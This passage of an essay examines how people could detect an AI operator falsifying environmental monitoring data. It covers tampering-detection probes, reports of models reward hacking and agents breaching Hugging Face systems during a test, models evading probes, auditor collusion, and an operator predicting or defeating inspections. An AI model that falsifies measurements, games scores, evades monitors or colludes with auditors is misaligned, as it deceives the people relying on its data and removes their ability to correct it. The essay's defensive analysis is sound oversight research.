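It is unclear how close this comes to the best possible result, for which the researchers used detectors trained with the true answers as a ceiling. They write in the results that no method came close to this ceiling on the diamond dataset, but in the dataset summary and discussion they write that the best methods nearly matched it. The blog post has the more cautious version, that no technique comes close to training on true labels.

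A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 can also raise many false alarms, which is a problem when people have to act on single alarms. If the scores of real and fake positives followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 95 percent of the fakes would also flag about a third of the real ones.

On the stories, the inconsistency probe again did best but was far from perfect, while a detector trained with the true answers made almost no mistakes. The novelty probe and concept erasure did somewhat worse. The baselines and exclusion fine-tuning failed or even tended to rate the fakes as more genuine. The inconsistency probe failed in a variant where each text stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. It probably learned to detect whether the overseer would notice something, which doesn't help find tampering that the overseer would miss.

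The inconsistency probe also beat the baselines on text properties, but stayed well below the ceiling. On the programs, none of the more advanced methods beat the baselines, and even training with the true answers worked poorly because the task was too hard for the models. In both datasets, measurements can disagree without tampering. For example, a wrong program may fail some tests and pass others, so mixed results are poor evidence of tampering.

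The models were small even for 2023, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and none of them tried to avoid detection. Roger and colleagues expect their simple methods to fail badly in some important cases.

### AI models that manipulate their own scores

AI models have since manipulated measurements without researchers constructing the false measurements for them. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, found that several leading models sometimes raised their scores by exploiting or altering the scoring instead of completing the task. When METR asked the models about such behaviour, they disavowed it. The models evidently had the information that people would object to what they did, which gives some support to the hope that researchers can find this information inside them.

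A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026) investigated the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* and concluded that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. Both reports concern tests of software skills, and there is no known case of an AI falsifying a habitability metric.

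### Detectors that look for anything unusual

A broader approach records a model's activations on trusted cases and raises an alarm when its activations on other cases differ, without needing a description of what tampering looks like. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, using models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. The trusted cases were easy questions with names from the honest set. The test questions were harder, used new names from both sets, and covered subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and the mood of a text.

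Their simplest detector measures how far the activations h lie from the trusted average μ:

distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Σ describes how the activations normally vary together, so a deviation increases the distance more in a direction where trusted cases hardly vary. For a single activation, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average.

The best detectors could also use the test cases, without labels showing which were faulty. They averaged an AUROC of 0.94 on a model from the French company Mistral but only 0.79 on Meta's Llama 3.1. Detectors generally did well on arithmetic, but on Llama's other tasks every average was below 0.8 and many were close to chance. Cases that were hard for one detector were usually hard for the others, so running several at once would help less than if they failed on different cases.

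Two of the datasets unintentionally tested how a change in the world affects a detector. In one set of science questions, the right answer was "true" for over 99 percent of the easy cases and "false" for over 99 percent of the hard ones. The city-population questions had a similar shift. Johnston and colleagues kept both datasets to see how the detectors would perform. Detection was poor on Llama, where only the population questions could be used for the comparison.

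A detector that learns from a growing collection of past test cases can reduce routine cheating over time. But to catch the first falsification of a metric, it has to work with the trusted cases alone, and detectors restricted this way did modestly worse than those with access to more data.

### Reading answers that a model withholds

Detecting that something is wrong still leaves people without the true value. Several researchers have therefore tried to recover the information itself.

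Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. One method of reading the activations listed the secret among its five best guesses at least once in ten attempts for 75 percent of the models, and another did so for 55 percent. A separate language model that saw only the hints guessed the word at least once in ten attempts for 95 percent. The researchers doubt that guessing from outside would work against a model hiding something more complicated. Still, the comparison is a warning against inspecting activations when checking the output would be easier. In a monitoring network, checking the output might mean comparing readings from two stations.

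A method that more closely parallels measurement is adapted from the concealed information test used in forensic interviews. In that test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among invented ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) does this with multiple-choice questions. On questions that a model had answered correctly, Dingeto calculated the average difference between its activations for the right option and for the wrong ones, which gives a direction in activation space. He then scored the options along this direction on questions where the model was hiding its answer, and took the highest-scoring option as the one it recognised.

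This method recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87 across eight models instructed to answer falsely. Accuracy was 0.28 to 0.40 on questions that the models couldn't answer, where guessing would give 0.25. When training had removed the knowledge from a model instead of hiding it, accuracy fell to about the level for unknown questions. The method can therefore help distinguish a model that conceals an answer from one that doesn't have it.

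An auditor could ask a monitoring AI whether yesterday's average at a station was 424, 426, 428 or 430 parts per million, then look inside the model to see which value it recognises, even if it reports a different one. This is untested. Dingeto's questions had answers that the models had learned in training, while a station's average is a new number that the AI may have processed only once. The auditor would also need to calibrate the method first on days with known values.

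Most of these test models are easier to examine than a capable falsifier would be. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) argues that if a few prompts are enough to make a model reveal its secret, success with that model shows little about more capable ones. A good test model should still have the information it withholds, withhold it only where its overseer couldn't find it independently, and keep withholding it under pressure. The paper's own models look for security flaws in code and don't report those that a weaker overseer would probably miss. The strongest resisted questioning and retraining much better than earlier test models did, but didn't withstand every attempt.

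A monitoring AI that behaved this way would falsify only the figures that nobody could check against a flask sample. Finke and colleagues tried to extract the hidden answers through questioning, adding noise and retraining, so their results don't show how well a probe would work on such a model.

### Applying the benchmark to a climate network

No published study appears to have tested any of these methods on an environmental monitoring network. CO2 shows how the benchmark could be translated. Let the good outcome be that the concentration rose by less than 2 parts per million over the past year. The measurements are the answers that different stations, flasks and satellites give to that question:

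| In the benchmark | In a CO2 network |
|---|---|
| Trusted cases | Years when people ran the instruments, and later periods they checked themselves |
| Untrusted cases | Other periods since the AI took over |
| Real positive | All records show a rise below 2, and the air agrees |
| Fake positive | All records show a rise below 2, but the air rose by 2.4 |
| Inconsistent case | The stations show a slow rise and the flasks a fast one |

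The trusted cases would include both outcomes, since the Mauna Loa record covers slow growth in the 1960s and much faster growth later. To build the detector, people would run the raw data from those years through the AI model, record its activations, and fit a probe to those activations. They would then run the model on current data and send someone to check the cases the probe scored as most suspicious. People would have to do all of this on computers that the AI does not operate.

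The most successful technique in the benchmark depends on cases where the measurements disagree. A real network has plenty of these, but most come from drifting sensors, clogged inlets and radio interference. A probe fitted to them could learn to recognise broken instruments and miss a fraud in which every instrument seems to work. There is already some sign of this problem in the benchmark, where the inconsistency probe did worse when measurements disagreed for innocent reasons.

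People could add better examples by staging some tampering themselves. Staff might secretly put a mislabelled gas cylinder into one station or alter a batch of archived readings, then record how the AI's activations respond. Roger and colleagues suggest producing examples of partial tampering this way, because an AI that tampers well would leave few such examples. However, the staged cases would show how the model handles other people's tampering, which may look different in its activations from tampering it does itself.

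The method also does not reliably show who tampered. If an official blocks an inlet and the AI correctly repairs the record using the neighbouring station, the AI's activations might contain signs of tampering even though the published figure is right. They might also contain such signs if the official leaves the inlet alone and the AI falsifies the record, making the published figure wrong.

Each fact in the benchmark is also either true or false, whereas a useful falsification of CO2 can be a few tenths of a part per million. A model might represent such an adjustment in almost the same way as an honest calibration correction. Roger and colleagues expect tampering detection to help with concrete results that people can measure soon after an AI acts, such as the output of a power plant whose AI operator hacks the electricity meters. These results include a single CO2 reading but not the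 heat content of the ocean over twenty years.

### When new conditions look like tampering

Both the anomaly detectors and the novelty probe flag unfamiliar activations as suspicious. This is reasonable in a vault where nothing should change, but almost every year CO2 reaches concentrations that no station has measured before.

Suppose the trusted data cover 2000 to 2026, when the carbon dioxide concentration rose fairly steadily from about 370 to 428 parts per million. The average is about 398 and the standard deviation about 17. If one activation follows the concentration and the detector raises an alarm at three standard deviations from the average, the threshold is 449. At 2.4 parts per million a year, the concentration reaches that level in about 2035, and from then on the detector flags every untampered reading.

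Suppose an AI-written program in the sensors holds the readings near 430 before they reach the model that people are examining. That model's activations stay within the trusted range, so the alarm doesn't go off. Falsified readings that show a stable planet can therefore look more normal than accurate readings that show change.

Averaging a detector's scores over many days doesn't solve this, because its errors on different days aren't independent. A rising concentration or an unusually warm season shifts all the scores in the same direction. If the errors were independent, averaging 16 daily scores would cut the noise to a quarter, and even a mediocre detector could identify tampering that lasted for weeks.

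A better remedy is to extend the trusted data. For CO2, technicians can run gas with 450 or 500 parts per million through an analyser today, which gives trusted readings at concentrations the open air won't reach for years. As the climate changes, they can also add periods they have checked with their own flasks. But if the AI can predict those checks, the probe may separate checked periods from unchecked ones instead of true readings from false ones. For ozone, archives already include the Antarctic ozone hole. Nobody can produce a trusted example of a warmer ocean or a forest under a climate that doesn't exist yet. Simulated data can fill part of that gap, as long as the AI doesn't recognise them as simulated.

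### Training against a detector

Redwood's researchers hope to use a good detector to train AI systems not to tamper. If the detector flags an action, the AI loses the reward for it. But this training may reward tampering that the detector misses. The 2023 benchmark did not include any training pressure to evade the detector, and Roger and colleagues name this as a main limitation.

Later work shows that the danger is real. Dingeto warns that a model trained to obscure what it recognises can defeat his method, and cites experiments by Bailey and colleagues in which models evaded probes entirely while keeping the harmful behaviour. Anyone using a probe as an audit should therefore keep its scores out of training, and preferably keep the probe secret. They could not then use that probe to train the AI to be honest, but they could build a separate detector for training and accept that it would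 become less reliable.

Dingeto's detector of concealment uses a copy of the model from before anyone changed its behaviour, and no such copy exists if the AI was deceptive from the start. An agency that rents an AI system over the internet usually receives only its outputs, so it can't record activations. The developer can record them, but the agency then has to trust what the developer reports.

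### Choosing where to send people

Forest monitoring may suit these methods better than CO2 monitoring because people can visit a forest after the AI has reported on it. Suppose an AI reports on 1,000 reserves and hides that 20 have been cleared. If inspectors visit 50 at random, they will find one false report on average. If a probe did as well as the best one did on the diamond dataset, and its scores again followed bell curves of equal width, the 50 reserves with the most suspicious scores would include about 12 of the 20.

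Inspectors should still visit some reserves at random, to estimate how many false reports the probe misses. If both kinds of visit find nothing, the random visits are the more reliable evidence, because the AI's activations don't affect which reserves people choose for them.

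## Inspections, auditors' incentives and control of the network

Random visits to forest reserves help only if the inspectors report what they find. They may have reasons not to, especially if the people they inspect also pay them. Economists have measured how much such incentives distorted pollution reports in India and China by comparing the reports with a second source of measurements.

### Auditors in Gujarat

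Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. A certified firm visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimneys, and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the firm. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Auditors evidently often skipped some measurements.

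The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A little over half carried on as before. For the rest, they changed four things:

- they assigned each factory an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year
- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements without notice, typically about ten days later
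- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles from boilers. The repeat measurements, called back-checks, put the share at 59 percent. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

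The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more honestly where the reforms applied, so the improvement did not come from choosing better firms. Six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than those in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings.

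The experiment can't show which reform mattered most, because the factories received all of them as a package. But reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Some cheating continued, as 39 percent of particle readings in the reformed group were still just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of back-checks. Factories also knew the dates of the ordinary audits in advance and could run their filters on those days. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

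### China's automated stations

Until about 2012, Chinese cities collected their own air-quality readings and sent them to the central authorities, who didn't validate them. A city could leave out its most polluted hours or report a lower number. The government then automated the stations city by city, so that readings went to Beijing in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the readings just before and just after the switch. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to ten micrometres across, immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher.

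The air itself had not become dirtier. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump on the dates of the switch, and the instruments and method for measuring PM10 stayed the same, according to an earlier version of the study, a working paper by Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) that covers 654 stations in 123 cities. Of the 74 cities with enough data to analyse individually, 33 showed a statistically significant rise in reported PM10. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air were more likely to have underreported it.

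The jump was also larger when officials had more to gain. Particles determined a city's official pollution score more than 90 percent of the time. Readings of nitrogen dioxide, which seldom affected the score, rose by only 6 percent after automation, and sulphur dioxide readings showed no clear change.

Automation made it harder to edit the readings, but officials could still influence what the stations measured. The officials in Xi'an put cotton in the inlets of stations that reported automatically. Officials could also influence the readings legally, by cleaning up only the air around the monitors. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025), local governments concentrated their pollution control near the stations, and the effect on whole cities was too small to distinguish from zero. Such a station can produce accurate readings that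 no longer represent the city.

In 2016 the central government took the stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. It chose the firms and covered their operating costs, much as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that cities then began to give other contracts to the firm that ran their stations. The probability that a city signed such a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points, from 12.5 percent before the reform. After a city's first such contract, its reported pollution fell by 3.3 to 5 percent, but satellite estimates for the same places didn't change.

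The extra contracts came mainly from cities whose party secretary was still young enough for promotion. This working paper infers collusion from statistical patterns and has no direct evidence that any city and firm made a deal. But the patterns are hard to explain otherwise, and they reveal a gap in the Gujarat design. Paying auditors from a central fund doesn't make them independent if they can earn money from the inspected party in other ways.

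### How many visits are enough

Suppose an operator has falsified a share f of the stations in a large network, and inspectors visit n stations at random. The probability that they visit at least one falsified station is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 5 percent, 59 visits give a probability of 95 percent. The number of visits needed depends little on the size of the network. A network of 200 stations needs 51, and one of 10,000 needs about 59.

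If the operator has falsified 1 percent of stations, inspectors need 299 visits. If it has falsified one in a thousand, 59 visits have only a 6 percent chance of including a falsified station. Random visits therefore work well against someone who wants to shift a global average, which requires falsifying many stations, but they will probably miss someone hiding one poisoned lake.

The formula also assumes that the station is still reporting falsely when the inspectors arrive. The officials in Xi'an had to climb onto a roof to remove the cotton, but an operator that alters readings in software can stop within a second. If it has a probability r of restoring honest readings in time, the effective share of falsified stations falls from f to f(1 − r). For f = 5 percent:

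| Chance that the operator restores honest readings in time | Chance of a discovery in 59 visits | Visits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 59 |
| 50% | 78% | 119 |
| 90% | 26% | 598 |
| 99% | 3% | 5,990 |
| 100% | 0% | No number is enough |

Inspectors who overlook half of the falsifications in front of them do as badly as those in the second row.

Even this table is optimistic, because it assumes that the AI system's chance of being warned about each visit is independent of the others. An AI system that can read the inspectors' calendar or books their flights will know about every visit. If there is a 50 percent chance that it has this access, the probability of a discovery in 59 visits is half of 95 percent, or about 48 percent, and more visits cannot raise it above 50 percent. Inspectors would do better to choose stations by rolling dice and to arrange their travel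 on paper.

Inspectors can also check readings the operator has already published. An inspector fills a flask with air a few hundred metres from a CO2 station, without entering the station or announcing the visit, and later compares the sample with the published reading for that hour. By the time the operator learns of the flask, it can't change the reading without leaving evidence. This works only if people can sample the same air or water from outside and the operator promptly publishes its readings, or at least their hashes.

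### AI systems as auditors

People can't recheck every reading from a global network, but AI systems could. However, an AI auditor is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the AI operator, and there is fairly good evidence that language models make similar mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choice. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 percent of the questions both got wrong,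 although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

Those models are no longer current, but later studies agree. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If k equally good forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

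k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth 1.2 independent models, and a thousand would be worth only 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1. The comparison with people is rough because the human figures come from other research, and forecasters who all miss the same surprise will have correlated errors however differently they think.

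Choosing an auditor from another developer may not help much. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a test in which one AI system audited a verdict and another judged the same claim. Replacing the auditor with a model from a different family did not make its verdicts more independent of the judge's. Two large models from different families made more similar errors than a large and a small model from the same family. The test was run only once, and some comparisons used only 22 to 32 cases.

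*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with specialised models for making such judgements, and found that the two kinds also tended to err on the same ones. The models may have learned the same habits in training. The human graders may also have followed unwritten conventions, in which case some of the shared errors come from the reference answers.

None of these experiments used environmental data, and all of them concern honest mistakes. Collusion would be worse, and an auditor and an operator that are copies of one model could collude without exchanging messages, because each could work out what the other would overlook. Training could also produce a lenient auditor by accident. Gujarat's auditors had reason to be lenient because factories could hire someone else. A developer that rewards an AI auditor for findings that operators don't dispute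 gives it much the same incentive.

Even so, there is a good case for using AI auditors on raw data, because people can check an alarm without trusting the system that raised it. If an auditor reports that someone changed a calibration constant on 3 March, a person can open the file and look. People have to trust the auditor only when it reports no problems. An agency that treats the absence of alarms as weak evidence that the data are sound, and follows up the alarms it gets, can gain a lot from even an unreliable or dishonest auditor, as long as the auditor doesn't raise so many false alarms that people stop checking.

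Suppose each of three AI auditors misses 30 percent of falsifications. If their errors were independent, only 2.7 percent would get past all three. If they have exactly the same blind spots, 30 percent would, though the auditors would still find the other 70 percent at little cost. Adding a hundred more AI auditors with the same blind spots would not reduce that 30 percent, but adding a human team that misses half of all falsifications, for unrelated reasons, would cut it to 15 percent.

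People can estimate these rates by planting falsifications themselves. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal for paying monitors in which the employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitors report it. An agency could do this with copies of raw data, adding a slow drift to one file and deleting hours from another, and count how many of the changes each auditor finds. Kim and colleagues recommend testing every AI judge against known answers for each model it evaluates. They found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. An auditor less capable than the operator could therefore pass errors they share and object to correct work where it would have made a mistake itself.

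The planted cases also have to look like ordinary data, or an auditor could recognize them and perform well only on those. The auditors should receive the instruments' raw readings directly, on computers the operator can't access, because an operator that supplies the data can decide what the auditors see.

### Terms to settle before the handover

People can negotiate best while they can still refuse to hand over the network. China's central government had too few specialists to run nearly 1,500 stations, so it hired contractors. Fisman and colleagues speculate that it didn't ban those firms from taking city contracts because a ban might have put them off bidding. A government that can't run a network itself has to offer terms that the operator will accept. Dependence on an AI operator would grow as the technicians who once ran the stations retire and nobody replaces them.

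An agreement would need to settle at least these points:

| Subject | Possible term | What the operator could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Signing keys | Several institutions each hold one, and a record needs all their signatures | Sign invented readings |
| Calibration standards | Laboratories run by people keep them, including some that the operator never handles | Shift every station at once |
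| Raw archives | Institutions in several countries receive the data directly from the instruments | Rewrite past readings |
| Sampling plans | Inspectors draw the sample after the operator has published its figures | Report honestly only at the sampled places |
| Rights of entry | Inspectors may enter without notice or consent and take instruments away | Prepare for visits |
| Spare instruments | People store them unconnected and keep crews who can use them | Become impossible to replace |
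| Auditors | A central fund pays them, and they may not do other business with the operator or its owner | Buy leniency |

*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* sets out the principle that each party needs to trust only the part it contributed. This principle is useful for more than signatures. For example, one institution could hold the calibration gas, another the raw archive and a third the list of stations to visit. The operator would then have to deceive or corrupt all three to falsify a figure without leaving a discrepancy.

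Inspectors would need stronger rights of entry than the Paris Agreement gives its reviewers, who need a country's consent to visit. An inspector who may look at an analyser but not open it will learn little about its software. An inspector who may remove the analyser can install a spare and test the original in a laboratory for weeks. Nobody can visit a satellite, so the nearest equivalent is to receive its instrument's raw counts at a ground station that people run themselves.

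Spare instruments are useless without people who know how to operate them. Crews could preserve this skill by running a tenth of the stations without the AI for a month each year, choosing different stations each time. This would also show whether the figures change when the AI is absent, as China's figures did when city officials lost control of the readings. The crews need secure funding, which even today's reference laboratories lack.

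Checking costs money, but the cost can be small compared with the benefits. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reforms cost about an extra $1,300 per factory, including what the factories spent on cleaner equipment, and that the benefit of lower pollution was $7,300.

### What happens when checks disagree

When two measurements disagree, that alone doesn't show which is wrong, so an operator that wants to delay action can always call for more investigation. Volkswagen's staff delayed American regulators for more than a year with technical explanations. To prevent this, the parties can agree beforehand on what will happen automatically if a discrepancy reaches a certain size.

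The rule has to allow for chance. Suppose people compare each of 1,300 stations with an independent measurement every month, which makes 15,600 comparisons a year. If errors follow a bell curve, about 42 honest comparisons a year will differ by more than three standard errors, but only about one will differ by more than four. Real errors produce large differences more often than a bell curve does. If every alarm shut down a station, people would soon abandon the rule, so the early steps need to be cheap and the drastic ones rare. An agreement might specify the following:

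- at three standard errors, the operator marks the figure as disputed and releases the raw data within a day
- at four, or if the dispute lasts a month, inspectors visit and install a spare instrument beside the original
- if the two instruments still disagree after another month, people take over the station and restore the last software version they had checked
- if this happens at several stations in one year, the operator loses control of the whole network until people have found the cause

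Governments need a figure to act on while a dispute lasts. If they use the more worrying of the two, nobody gains by causing a dispute to protect a reassuring figure. But someone who wanted to close a rival's factory could exploit this rule by falsifying a reading to make it more worrying. That is a reason to keep the default temporary and to send inspectors quickly, but it is a small risk compared with that of using the operator's figure.

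Missing data should count as a disagreement too, or an operator could let an instrument fail whenever the readings are bad. China tightened its rules on missing data when it automated the stations. A daily average for PM10 then required at least 20 hours of readings instead of 12, and a yearly average required at least 324 days instead of 60. Under the old rule, a city could have left out the worst 305 days of the year and still published an annual figure.

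### An operator far more capable than its inspectors

Sceptics can object that all of this assumes people can outwit the operator. A far more capable AI system might predict the visits however carefully people planned them, find flaws in methods that experts consider sound, or persuade an inspector to look away. Even human officials in Xi'an got past the rule against entering the station. People also can't test their inspectors against an opponent more capable than any they have met, so they couldn't tell if the inspections had stopped working.

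Every independent check adds something else the operator has to falsify. If the operator has a 99 percent chance of getting past any one check, its chance of getting past 20 independent checks in a year is 82 percent. If people repeat those checks every year for ten years, its chance of getting past all 200 is only 13 percent. Some checks also work without inspectors having to outwit the operator. The operator can't change the air in a flask that a laboratory sealed years ago, or the height of the water against a post in a harbour, without acting physically at that place or finding a person who will.

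Both the 99 percent figure and the assumption that the checks are independent are open to dispute. If the operator's chance of getting through each check is 99.9 percent, its chance of getting through all 200 is 82 percent. If a single method defeats every check, such as controlling the computers on which all the inspectors compare their results, the chance stays at 99 percent however many checks there are. Extra checks also involve extra people, each of whom the operator might deceive or bribe.

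The objection is probably right about an operator with unlimited ability and access to everything, but people don't have to grant that access. An AI system might become more capable without anyone intending it, whereas somebody has to decide to give it access to the calibration laboratory, the archive and the inspectors' travel bookings. The objection is therefore a stronger argument for withholding some of that access than for giving up on inspections. Inspections are also likely to catch less capable systems that tamper clumsily, which could warn people before they grant more access. A clean record for one system is weak evidence about a more capable successor, so people would have to negotiate access again for each new system.

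### Power to act on what inspectors find

Accurate reports reduced pollution in Gujarat only where the regulator was likely to punish the polluter. The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. When a reading exceeded ten times the legal limit, more than 70 percent of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the factory's electricity. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, the share was under 10 percent. Factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from a truthful audit, and the proportion of readings within the limit hardly changed.

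False readings weakened enforcement in China, and without enforcement even accurate readings were of little use. After a city gave business to the firm running its monitoring stations, officials took fewer air pollution enforcement actions against factories within 15 kilometres of a monitor, because lower readings had removed much of the pressure to act.

If an AI system operates the monitoring network, people need the power to remove it and to deal with any harm it has hidden. They can lose both powers even if the inspection agreement stays the same. If the same system also ran the electricity grid, a government that caught it falsifying ocean temperatures might be unable to disconnect it without causing a blackout. If the order to disconnect it had to travel over a network it controlled, the order might never arrive. An agreement on monitoring should name the people who can remove the operator,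 give them a physical way to do it, and require them to practise while other systems can still take over the work.
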